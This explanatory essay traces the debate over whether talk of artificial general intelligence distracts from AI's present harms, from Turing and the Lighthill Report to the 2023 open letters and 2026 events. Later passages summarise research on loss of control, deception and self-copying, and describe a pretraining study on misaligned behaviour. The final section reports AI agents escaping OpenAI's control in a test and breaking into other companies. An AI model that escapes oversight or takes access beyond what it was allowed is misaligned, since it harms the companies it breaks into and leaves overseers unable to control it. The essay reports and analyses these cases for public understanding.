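# The dispute over whether discussing artificial general intelligence helps or hinders work on AI's present harms

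## What exactly is in dispute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already writes software, sorts job applications and produces convincing fake photographs. Several of the companies developing it intend to build systems that outperform people at nearly every mental task. Researchers, campaigners and officials have disagreed for decades about whether such systems deserve discussion. Since 2023 they have mostly disagreed about whether discussing them draws attention away from the harm AI does today. Critics say it does, a claim called the distraction hypothesis. Defenders reply that concern about future systems and concern about present harms support each other.

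### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Writers define it in rival ways, and there is no agreed test for it. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Asterisk essay written jointly by people who expect AGI soon and people who doubt that, gives one of the more concrete descriptions. It describes "humans in the cloud", systems that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top people do. An AI would fit this description if a firm could use it as an accountant in March and move it to contract law in April without anyone rebuilding it.

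Superintelligence is AI that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", in the words of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is far from superintelligent, because it can only play chess. A single system that outperformed the best chemists at chemistry and the best diplomats at negotiation would be getting close.

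Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to make its own overthrow impossible would count, even if nobody died. But people who work on the social harms of AI often use "existential" for threats to the survival of a particular person or community, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. Two people can therefore agree that AI poses an existential risk but mean different things by it.

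Present harms are the damage AI does now, such as biased decisions, lost jobs, surveillance and pollution from data centres. Another example is a stranger using AI to paste a woman's face into a pornographic video. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, count such imagery among the well-documented harms, along with scams and blackmail. They add that systematic data on how common or severe these harms are remain limited.

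People usually call possible damage from AI more capable than today's "long-term risk," even when they expect the damage within a few years.

### Two questions

People often argue about whether advanced AI is dangerous when they disagree about whether discussing the danger does any good. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) give an example in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, and cited a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superintelligence being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the risk at that point, which a survey about arrival dates cannot settle.

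Since the questions are separate, there are four ways to answer the pair, and each has had its adherents or at least its advocates.

The best-known campaigns answer yes to both. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published in May 2023, lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The organisers said they wanted to "open up discussion" because experts found the most severe risks hard to raise in public. The Future of Life Institute went further, asking for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its petition has drawn more than 71,000 signatures. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for a delay until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). These campaigns make sense only if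 publicity can change what companies and governments do.

Someone can also believe that the danger is real and that talking about it does harm. *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes how this could happen. A person tries to persuade a friend that AI could become enormously powerful within their lifetimes and that building it in haste could be disastrous for everyone. The friend takes in only the first idea, which is easier to grasp, and concludes that the right country or company had better get there first. Karnofsky reports having seen this happen in several significant instances but declines to give specific examples, so outsiders cannot check how common the pattern is. National security officials are the greatest worry for Karnofsky, because they habitually ask who is ahead. Karnofsky concedes one could argue that efforts to raise awareness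 have so far done more harm than good by drawing investment into AI, but does not accept that conclusion.

Talk about dangerous AI might add to the danger more directly, because language models learn from text and a good deal of that text is about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on varying amounts of writing about AI. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its makers' intentions, produced noticeably more misaligned behaviour. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later stages of training weakened both effects without removing them. The models are small by current standards, and the researchers chose how much of this writing to include. The result is also a poor argument for silence, since it suggests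 that more writing about well-behaved AI would help.

Some people doubt the danger and still want it discussed. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of their work. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report that the panel was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and of any large-scale loss of control. The panellists still wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a sharper definition of the explosion they doubted. They complained that laypeople and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked nearer problems, an early version of the distraction hypothesis, yet they also proposed telling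 the public how unlikely those outcomes were.

The panel's scepticism did not last. About five years later, Selman's slides *Intelligence Explosion* recorded a change of sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. Eric Horvitz, Selman's co-chair, signed the extinction statement in 2023. More recent doubters include the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to spread gradually, much as electricity did. But the *Common Ground* essay, which they co-wrote, accepts that rapid gains in capability could be catastrophic if a company achieved them in secret.

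The last group sees neither a serious danger nor any use in discussing one. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, who in 2016 called such worries "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". They also quote the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who compared fear of advanced AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Since nobody has set foot there, he asked, "how can we productively worry about this problem now?" Taken literally, Ng's remark is about whether discussing the danger is useful, though it is usually read as denying the danger. Overcrowding on Mars might one day be dreadful without that being a reason to start planning for it now.

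### What "productive" could mean

Ng's word "productively" covers at least three effects of discussion. Anyone testing the claim needs to separate them first, because a finding about one is little evidence about the others.

The simplest question is whether discussing artificial general intelligence changes how much people worry about AI's present harms. A reader who has just seen a headline about extinction may care less about biased software, more, or the same amount. An experiment can test this by showing the headline to one group and something unrelated to another, then asking both about present harms.

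Effects on institutions are harder to trace. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money, so topics may displace one another there even if they do not in people's minds. The *International AI Safety Report* is a small example. Its 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped those topics when they narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A critic could call this an example of the distraction hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a division of labour with other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, and they kept scams, intimate deepfakes and effects on jobs. Choosing between the two accounts would require knowing whether the dropped topics received less attention overall, which the reports' tables of contents cannot show.

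The dispute also concerns the quality of research. Discussing AGI might lead to clearer concepts and better experiments, or it might reward loose speculation. The *Common Ground* essay is modest evidence that it helps. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants from both sides looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. They have since been working together on measurements that would show which side's predictions are coming true.

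Bristow and colleagues argue that many of the contested claims can be tested empirically, including the claim that the two concerns compete for attention and resources. But a test has to measure the specific effect claimed, because a warning about extinction could leave every reader as concerned about present harms as before and still shift a parliament's agenda away from those harms.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

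Writers on AI have long sorted its problems into near-term and long-term ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone object that this pair of words runs four distinctions together:

- the capability of the system, from today's AI to something far more advanced
- the time at which its effects on society arrive
- how certain and well understood those effects are
- how extreme they are

Each distinction is a matter of degree, and even careful authors switch between them. Prunkl and Whittlestone found one guide to AI policy that defined near-term issues by when they arise but long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Three cases show how differently the distinctions can classify the same issue.

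| Case | Capability | Timing of effects | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Ordinary, available now | Immediate, perhaps lasting decades | Fairly high | Serious for each applicant, far from catastrophic |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Today's more capable systems | Already under way | High that it happens, low on who gains | From a stolen password to a crippled power grid |
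| Loss of control over superintelligence | Beyond today's systems | Unknown; perhaps within a decade or so | Low | Up to extinction |

The hiring tool seems like a near-term problem in every respect except how long its effects could last. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise the possibility that today's algorithms could entrench injustice in ways that do lasting and irreversible damage to equality. If screening software shut one group out of good jobs for a generation, that group's children would start with less. Simple software would then have had a long-term effect, which fits neither category if researchers sort problems only into near-term and long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone place most of their own work in roughly this area, the later effects of near- and medium-term capabilities, because they think other researchers have neglected it.

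Since 2009, AI-enabled cyberattack has gone from a speculative risk to a documented one. The 2009 panel knew of no malicious use of AI advances and could only imagine malware that learned and reasoned. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were actively using general-purpose AI, and that in one competition an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published that August, lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos among the systems with frontier-level offensive skills and recommends monitoring them in case they come to power agents that attack on their own. The 2009 panel had urged research on the threat before there was any evidence of it. That looks wise now, though the advice may not have made anyone safer.

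Loss of control is closest to what most people mean by a long-term risk. The *Singapore Consensus* uses the term for AI systems that come to operate "outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control", whether people cede control bit by bit or the systems actively undermine it. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. Systems have improved since, and the *Singapore Consensus* already mentions early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed AI is "an imminent concern". "Long-term" is an odd label for a danger that some expect within two decades. The three believers among the *Common Ground* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for AGI in its strong form, and they expect superintelligence to follow quickly.

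On certainty, the most systematic assessment is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026). They graded 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-copying, and rated the overall case "weakly plausible". This rating describes the strength of the evidence and does not estimate the probability of loss of control. The evidence was weak mainly because the test settings were artificial. The systems tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues, three of whom list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation, advise regulators with limited resources neither to dismiss the risk nor to divert effort from risks with better evidence. Loss of control also varies in extremity, and they cite an earlier classification that ranges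 from mild deviations people can easily correct to severe failures they can hardly interrupt.

Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the last two distinctions divide researchers most. Work on the most extreme outcomes requires speculation, so researchers who insist on well-understood problems will mostly avoid it. Moral views also divide researchers. Someone who believes that the worst-off should be helped first has reason to work on biased software, however likely a catastrophe is.

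These differences have led to two labels for people. The "AI ethics community" is the researchers and advocates who work mainly on fairness, accountability and present harms, and the "AI safety community" is those who work mainly on keeping advanced AI reliable and under human control. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis in the philosophy of science, uses much the same division but warns that its borders are fluid and its names contested. Bristow and colleagues say the names cause resentment partly because believing in a duty to future generations is also an ethical view, and a biased policing system is also a safety problem for the people it singles out. Many people fit both descriptions, and many others, including security engineers, open-source developers and most regulators, fit neither.

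## How did talk of human-level AI lose its respectability and regain it?

The computing pioneer Alan Turing argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester, that machines able to think would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. The title suggests he knew this would sound heretical. He predicted great opposition to such machines, including from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs.

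Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's warnings from the same year. Even if people controlled thinking machines by switching off the power at strategic moments, Turing said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He called this a "new danger" and thought it a fair cause for anxiety.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, each such machine could design a better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", a prospect the 2009 panel would later doubt. In a passage that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided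 it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. Good was hopeful, and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early.

Both arguments described what would follow if someone built a machine cleverer than people, so neither needed a date. Good gave dates anyway. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that Good guessed in 1962 that the explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 Good had moved his guess to about 1994, give or take ten years.

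### Forecasts that failed

The founders of AI research were as confident as Good. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics took seriously. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

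*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a RAND Corporation paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, compared Simon's predictions with the results so far. In October 1960, the chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Meanwhile, other scholars, relying on reports of the program, were telling audiences that machines already played well. A leading cyberneticist had praised a geometry program for discovering a proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus pointed out that it proved a schoolroom theorem about isosceles triangles, and that scholars credited the proof to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD.

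Dreyfus saw the same sequence in translation and pattern recognition. Researchers solved the easy problems quickly, took this as a first step toward general intelligence, and then stopped making progress. He attributed the stall to abilities that people had and the programs of the day lacked. A good chess player notices that one corner of the board matters without checking every move, and a listener settles on the likely meaning of an ambiguous sentence without listing the alternatives. A program had to check the possibilities one by one, and there were soon too many to check.

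AI researchers took this badly. Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" that addressed Dreyfus's charge that Simon had hidden the difficulties. Muehlhauser expected to side with the 1965 paper's detractors, but he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and found that the few researchers who replied often misrepresented them. Dreyfus's forecast has held up less well. He expected real progress on the hardest kinds of problem to require "computers of an entirely different sort", but today's language models run on digital computers.

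Unlike Dreyfus, Britain's Science Research Council could withhold funding. When applications for AI funding mounted up, it asked an outsider, the applied mathematician James Lighthill, for an opinion. He spent two months reading the literature and consulting people in the field. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he approved of automating specific tasks and of using computers to model the brain, but criticized the work meant to join these into a single science, chiefly robots and general problem-solving programs. He wrote that a general-purpose program, the field's "coveted long-term goal", seemed "as remote as ever".

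Lighthill's main reason was the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its items grows far faster, so a method that works for a few toy blocks on a table fails in a kitchen. Programs worked only when people had built in extensive knowledge of one narrow subject. The best chess programs of 1972 played like a decent club player, and he credited even that to the human skill behind their scoring rules.

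Lighthill was also irritated by what researchers were still saying. "Able and respected scientists" had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He compared these letters with the field's record and decided that his own forecasts would leave out anything after the end of the century, because such speculation was "too uncertain to justify mentioning". That rule would have prevented anyone advising a research council from discussing Turing's danger, however bad it might be. The rule is easier to understand given that Lighthill was deciding what to fund, but he did not consider whether a machine that outthought people would be dangerous.

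Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist whose reply appeared with the report, objected that the research it condemned had a good aim of its own, to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. But according to an overview published with it, the report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade.

Later accounts have exaggerated the early boasts. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser read the passage in context and found that Simon also expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs, including some kinds of problem solving. Minsky denied having told *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. In a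 1972 poll of the field, 42% of the 67 computer scientists who answered put adult-level machine intelligence more than 50 years off. The famous optimists may not have been typical, but they were the ones people remembered, and their forecasts damaged the whole field's reputation.

### Two decades of narrower claims

In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote, "As a field, artificial intelligence has always been on the border of respectability ..." One way to stay respectable was to stop talking about human-level machines. In a later collection of published forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992. The collection may have missed some, but omissions alone are unlikely to explain the contrast with the 1960s.

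Researchers turned to expert systems, programs that captured what specialists knew about one job. The first commercial success, R1, configured orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. Customers could buy an expert system without believing that machines could think. Accounts differ on how hard the 1970s were for the field. Nils Nilsson, one of its pioneers, called the years from 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

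Older researchers were nervous about the money flowing into AI. At a panel in 1984, when investment was near its peak, they warned of an "AI winter" if expectations ran ahead of results again, and McDermott urged the field to discipline itself and educate the public. Patrick Winston of MIT had already said that when funding was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The winter came anyway, in the late 1980s, and Mitchell notes that the field's reputation suffered again. The disappointment this time was mostly over commercial software, but it is unlikely to have encouraged anyone to bring up superintelligence.

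Nilsson thought the silence also did harm. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995) he described how the field had moved from programs with general abilities to specialised ones, and he hoped that it was about to move back. He also complained that concern for "respectability" had had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers", who had made solid progress on modest goals and did not want to risk it. In 2005 he published an article titled *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He was urging researchers to take the goal seriously, though many of his colleagues would have used the same words to dismiss it.

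### A new name for an old ambition

People who still wanted to build a general intelligence needed a name for it, because "artificial intelligence" had come to mean spam filters and route planners. The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" had appeared in a discussion of danger, a 1997 article by the physicist Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security, but few people noticed it then. Gubrud used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could take the place of human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.

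The name caught on through a book. Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection in about 2002 on AI at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial, presumably because it implied that other researchers' work was not real AI. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but found nothing better. A few years later someone told him about Gubrud's article, and he met Gubrud at an AGI conference in 2010.

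By 2011 Goertzel thought the term was gaining ground among scientists as well as futurists. Legg, however, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s had put a person on the "lunatic fringe", and that people at conferences were still rolling their eyes when he and two others founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. Both men were looking back on a project they had championed, and founders may exaggerate how much others doubted them. But the irritation of the 2009 panel of leading researchers at futurists and their talk of radical outcomes suggests that Legg was not exaggerating much.

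### The return

In the early 2010s neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules that people write, became very good at recognising images and speech. Mitchell writes that a new round of optimism about "general", "true" or "human-level" AI followed. In 2014 Google, one of the world's richest companies, bought DeepMind, whose declared aim was AGI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the same year. In it he considered what would happen if Good's intelligence explosion produced a machine with goals that did not suit us. He argued that controlling such a machine could be so difficult that research should start decades ahead, though he did not claim that one was close. He admitted in the preface that he had probably made many mistakes. His argument was easier to defend than Good's guesses at a date because it did not depend on anything happening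 by a particular year. Critics could complain, with some justification, that other evidence was also unlikely to refute it soon.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many prominent AI researchers signed it. The letter was mild enough for the researchers to sign without embarrassment. It did not mention extinction, and the attached research agenda discussed unemployment, liability for self-driving cars and privacy before machines that people might fail to control. Musk gave $10 million for such research, of which $1.5 million went towards a centre that Bostrom would lead.

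Later that month, GBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015), a commentary by a self-described sceptic, dismissed the subject as science fiction and "an Artificial Problem", arguing that nobody had yet made a system that was "even a little bit intelligent".

Andrew Ng made his remark about overpopulation on Mars that March. It carried weight because he was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu and had done as much as almost anyone to make neural networks work. Ng did not object to ambitious AI. He doubted that anyone could worry productively so far ahead, a position close to Lighthill's rule, except that Lighthill had applied the rule to AI's promises as well.

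The best-known reply comes from Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of arguments against worrying about AI risk, quotes it. Russell argues that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He says a better comparison is a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe on arrival.

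This refutes Ng's comparison, but not a milder version of his point. The same survey quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who was happy for people to raise awareness and sketch possibilities. But he thought proposing specific safety mechanisms for AGI was futile, like trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Russell's analogy doesn't answer this objection, because his settlers already know that people need air.

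### The poll of AAAI fellows

By 2016 both sides wanted to show that experts agreed with them. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, distrusted the survey Bostrom had relied on to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, partly because some of its respondents were recruited at AGI conferences. So he polled a group of the field's most distinguished members, the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September.

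He gave 193 fellows Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, roughly an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty replied.

| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of the 80 replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. The headline made a stronger claim, that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

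Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in the same magazine in November. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about threats. In the survey he distrusted, which did include a question about them, more than half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or very badly for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also objected to treating 25 years as the limit of what anyone can foresee. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Bostrom had written that the dates in his own survey were probably too early. Etzioni's reasoning would imply that neither Russell nor Bostrom considered superintelligence a threat.

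Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument. In the same table, 75% of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive eventually, and the third row groups someone who expected it in 2042 with someone who expected it in 2500. Still, Etzioni had usefully shown that hardly any of these senior researchers expected superintelligence soon, at a time when a newspaper reader might have thought otherwise. Researchers have since answered better questions in much larger surveys.

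The exchange also showed how respectable the subject had become. Two professors and the head of a research institute were arguing about superintelligence in a magazine published by MIT, and Etzioni had thought it worth asking 193 of the field's most eminent people when they expected it to arrive. In October, the White House published a report on the future of AI that seriously discussed the long-term concerns about general AI, though it concluded that they should have little effect on current policy.

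### The charge of distraction

Once human-level AI had become a respectable topic, its critics needed a stronger objection than calling it silly. In June 2016, some months before Etzioni's poll, Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, argued in an essay for *The New York Times* that AI was already harming people who were seldom part of the conversation. Her examples included software that American courts used to predict reoffending, which was about twice as likely to wrongly label black defendants high-risk as it was white defendants. She observed that the people who spoke most loudly about superintelligence were affluent white men, and suggested that a machine that might overpower them was perhaps the biggest threat they faced.

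The members of the 2009 panel had also complained that futurists overlooked nearer problems, but they were mainly protecting their field's reputation. Crawford was speaking for the people the software misjudged. Her argument does not depend on superintelligence being impossible, and Russell's reply to Ng does not address it. Someone could accept all of Bostrom's reasoning and still ask why a future danger to everyone should get more attention than an injustice that some people already face.

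That October, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo extended the charge to researchers in a *Nature* article called *There is a blind spot in AI research*. They argued that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use in hospitals, courts and workplaces. They wanted a "social-systems analysis" that would examine how a system affected the people around it at every stage from its conception to its regulation. There were no agreed methods for this, and Crawford and Calo were surely right that this was a gap. It is less clear that fear of superintelligence had caused it. Neither article measured how researchers or journalists divided their time, and the field had neglected the social effects of its products for decades when hardly anyone in it mentioned superintelligence.

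The charge persisted, and the other side sometimes provoked it. In a 2020 review of the literature, Prunkl and Whittlestone described hostility in both directions. One camp called long-term concerns overblown and a distraction, while some in the other suggested that long-term problems mattered far more than any near-term ones.

In the summer of that year, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in fields from computing to literature about the stories people tell about AI for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The interviewees thought the "dominant" stories now included machines surpassing human intelligence and taking over, and AI curing every social problem. They thought such stories kept the public from understanding what the technology could do, and that duller ones about care homes or household chores went untold because they attracted less attention. The study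 recorded impressions rather than counting stories, so it cannot establish how dominant the takeover story was. Still, the scholars' complaint about its prominence contrasts with Good's complaint 55 years earlier that hardly anyone outside science fiction would tell it.

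## How did the dispute reach the general public after 2022?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers in fluent prose, in November 2022, and tens of millions of people had used it within months. Until then, the argument over superintelligence had gone on mostly in journals, at conferences and in a few magazines. General news outlets have covered it widely twice since, in the spring of 2023 and in September 2026. Both times critics soon replied, as Crawford had in 2016, that warnings about superintelligence drew attention away from harm AI was already doing.

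### Two open letters

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model than its predecessors. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and Stuart Russell. The letter is best remembered for asking whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation, but it also asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and take over jobs that people find fulfilling.

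The institute cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), among other works, as evidence that AI posed profound risks. The paper calls language models parrots because, in its account, they stitch together likely sequences of words without understanding them. Time magazine counts it among the most influential recent papers in AI ethics and says it argued that the models were biased because their makers had chosen speed over safety. Timnit Gebru, one of its writers, lost her job as co-lead of Google's ethical AI team in 2020 after refusing to take her name off the paper. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

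Gebru and three co-authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation. In a reply on 31 March, they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, and noted that they had made similar ones in 2021. But they thought fearmongering had overshadowed these proposals. They said phrases like "powerful digital minds" made harm sound like something software would do by itself, and they blamed the people and companies that deployed it instead. They listed the harms as exploited workers, large-scale data theft, synthetic media that spread prejudice and polluted public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

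The two sides were fairly close on policy. Both wanted labels on AI-generated media and tougher regulation, and both had named misinformation as a harm. The critics still thought it dangerous to put those proposals next to a warning about the end of civilisation, because they expected readers to remember only the warning. They were right about what people would remember from the letter, but we cannot tell from this whether anyone came to care less about misinformation.

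No major laboratory paused after the March letter. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks had helped make the new systems possible, announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by Hinton and by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike the March letter, the statement did not mention jobs or propaganda, which made it much easier to criticize for neglecting AI's present harms.

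Bender told Vice that the statement looked like "a media stunt" meant to make the technology seem more powerful than it was and to take the focus off harms such as bias reproduced at scale and a polluted "information ecosystem". Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, called it a misdirection of public attention. An essay in the science magazine Undark imagined that mitigating the risk of extinction would in practice mean vague white papers, workshops led by "speculative philosophers" and donations to sympathetic computer science laboratories. These would require little compared with reversing AI's effects on jobs, inequality and the environment. The Nation asked why Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had threatened to leave the European Union over its planned AI rules if he thought the technology so dangerous.

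By 7 June 2023, the press was covering the dispute itself. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, described the fear of extinction as an extreme position competing with at least two others for control of the narrative.

### *Nature* tells people to stop

On 27 June *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial gave the journal's own position. Crawford and Calo had made a similar case in *Nature* seven years earlier, but as outside contributors.

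The editors had two main objections to the talk of doomsday. The first was that it feeds a race between nations, because every government will want to have and control an all-powerful machine. The race benefits technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the arguments for regulating them, presumably because no government wants to slow down its own side. The second objection was that a "homogeneous group" of executives and technologists had come to dominate the conversation while other communities were left out. The editors quoted Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, as saying that industry leaders' letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

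A person can believe in the danger and still accept the first objection. Karnofsky, who believes in it, voiced much the same fear in 2023 about friends and officials who hear only that AI will be powerful. But the editors gave no evidence that talk of extinction was driving the race. Governments had obvious commercial and military reasons to want AI anyway, and the editors wrote that an arms race in AI-powered military technology was already under way. The second objection was easier to check, since anyone could read the list of signatories and see how many ran or advised AI companies. It is a fair complaint about who was being heard, but it does not show that a more varied group would have worried less about extinction.

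The headline also overstated the editors' objection. They warned that the military arms race was raising the risk of catastrophic conflict, which they called "doomsday, perhaps, but not of the sort much discussed". They evidently did not object to discussing a catastrophe caused by weapons that armies were already developing.

People who had already been making the same argument welcomed *Nature*'s editorial. The AI Now Institute reposted its central passage. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, had called extinction talk a ghost story that was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needed to solve, and the AI researcher Deborah Raji had complained of a science-fiction narrative. *Scientific American* later ran an essay by Hanna and Bender, titled *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction* in print. The philosopher Huw Price and a colleague replied that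 *Nature* had failed to consider the consequences of being wrong. The editors had called for an end to extinction talk, but it continued, and that November the British government held an international summit on the risks of advanced AI.

### The quieter years

Public alarm then subsided for almost three years, though the warnings continued. The most prominent was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Soares is its president. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would end up with goals nobody chose and kill everyone in pursuing them, so governments should agree to stop anyone from building one.

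The book sold well and divided its reviewers. *The Guardian*'s reviewer found it clear but its conclusions hard to accept. In *New Scientist*, Jacob Aron called it readable but fatally flawed, and recommended worrying about problems that already exist. In *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares had made no scientific case and that doomsayers were useful to the AI industry. Aron's and Becker's conclusions were similar to those of the *Nature* editorial, although the book attacks the companies and demands that they stop. The book kept the argument going among people who already followed it, but caused far less commotion than a single social media post did a year later.

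### A resignation

Before that post, in late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face. Nobody could have cited such an incident in 2023. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their own agents had broken into other companies, as Futrelle recounts in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026). More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies also called in July for tools to slow down automated AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, was risky. He favoured binding rules to moderate the pace.

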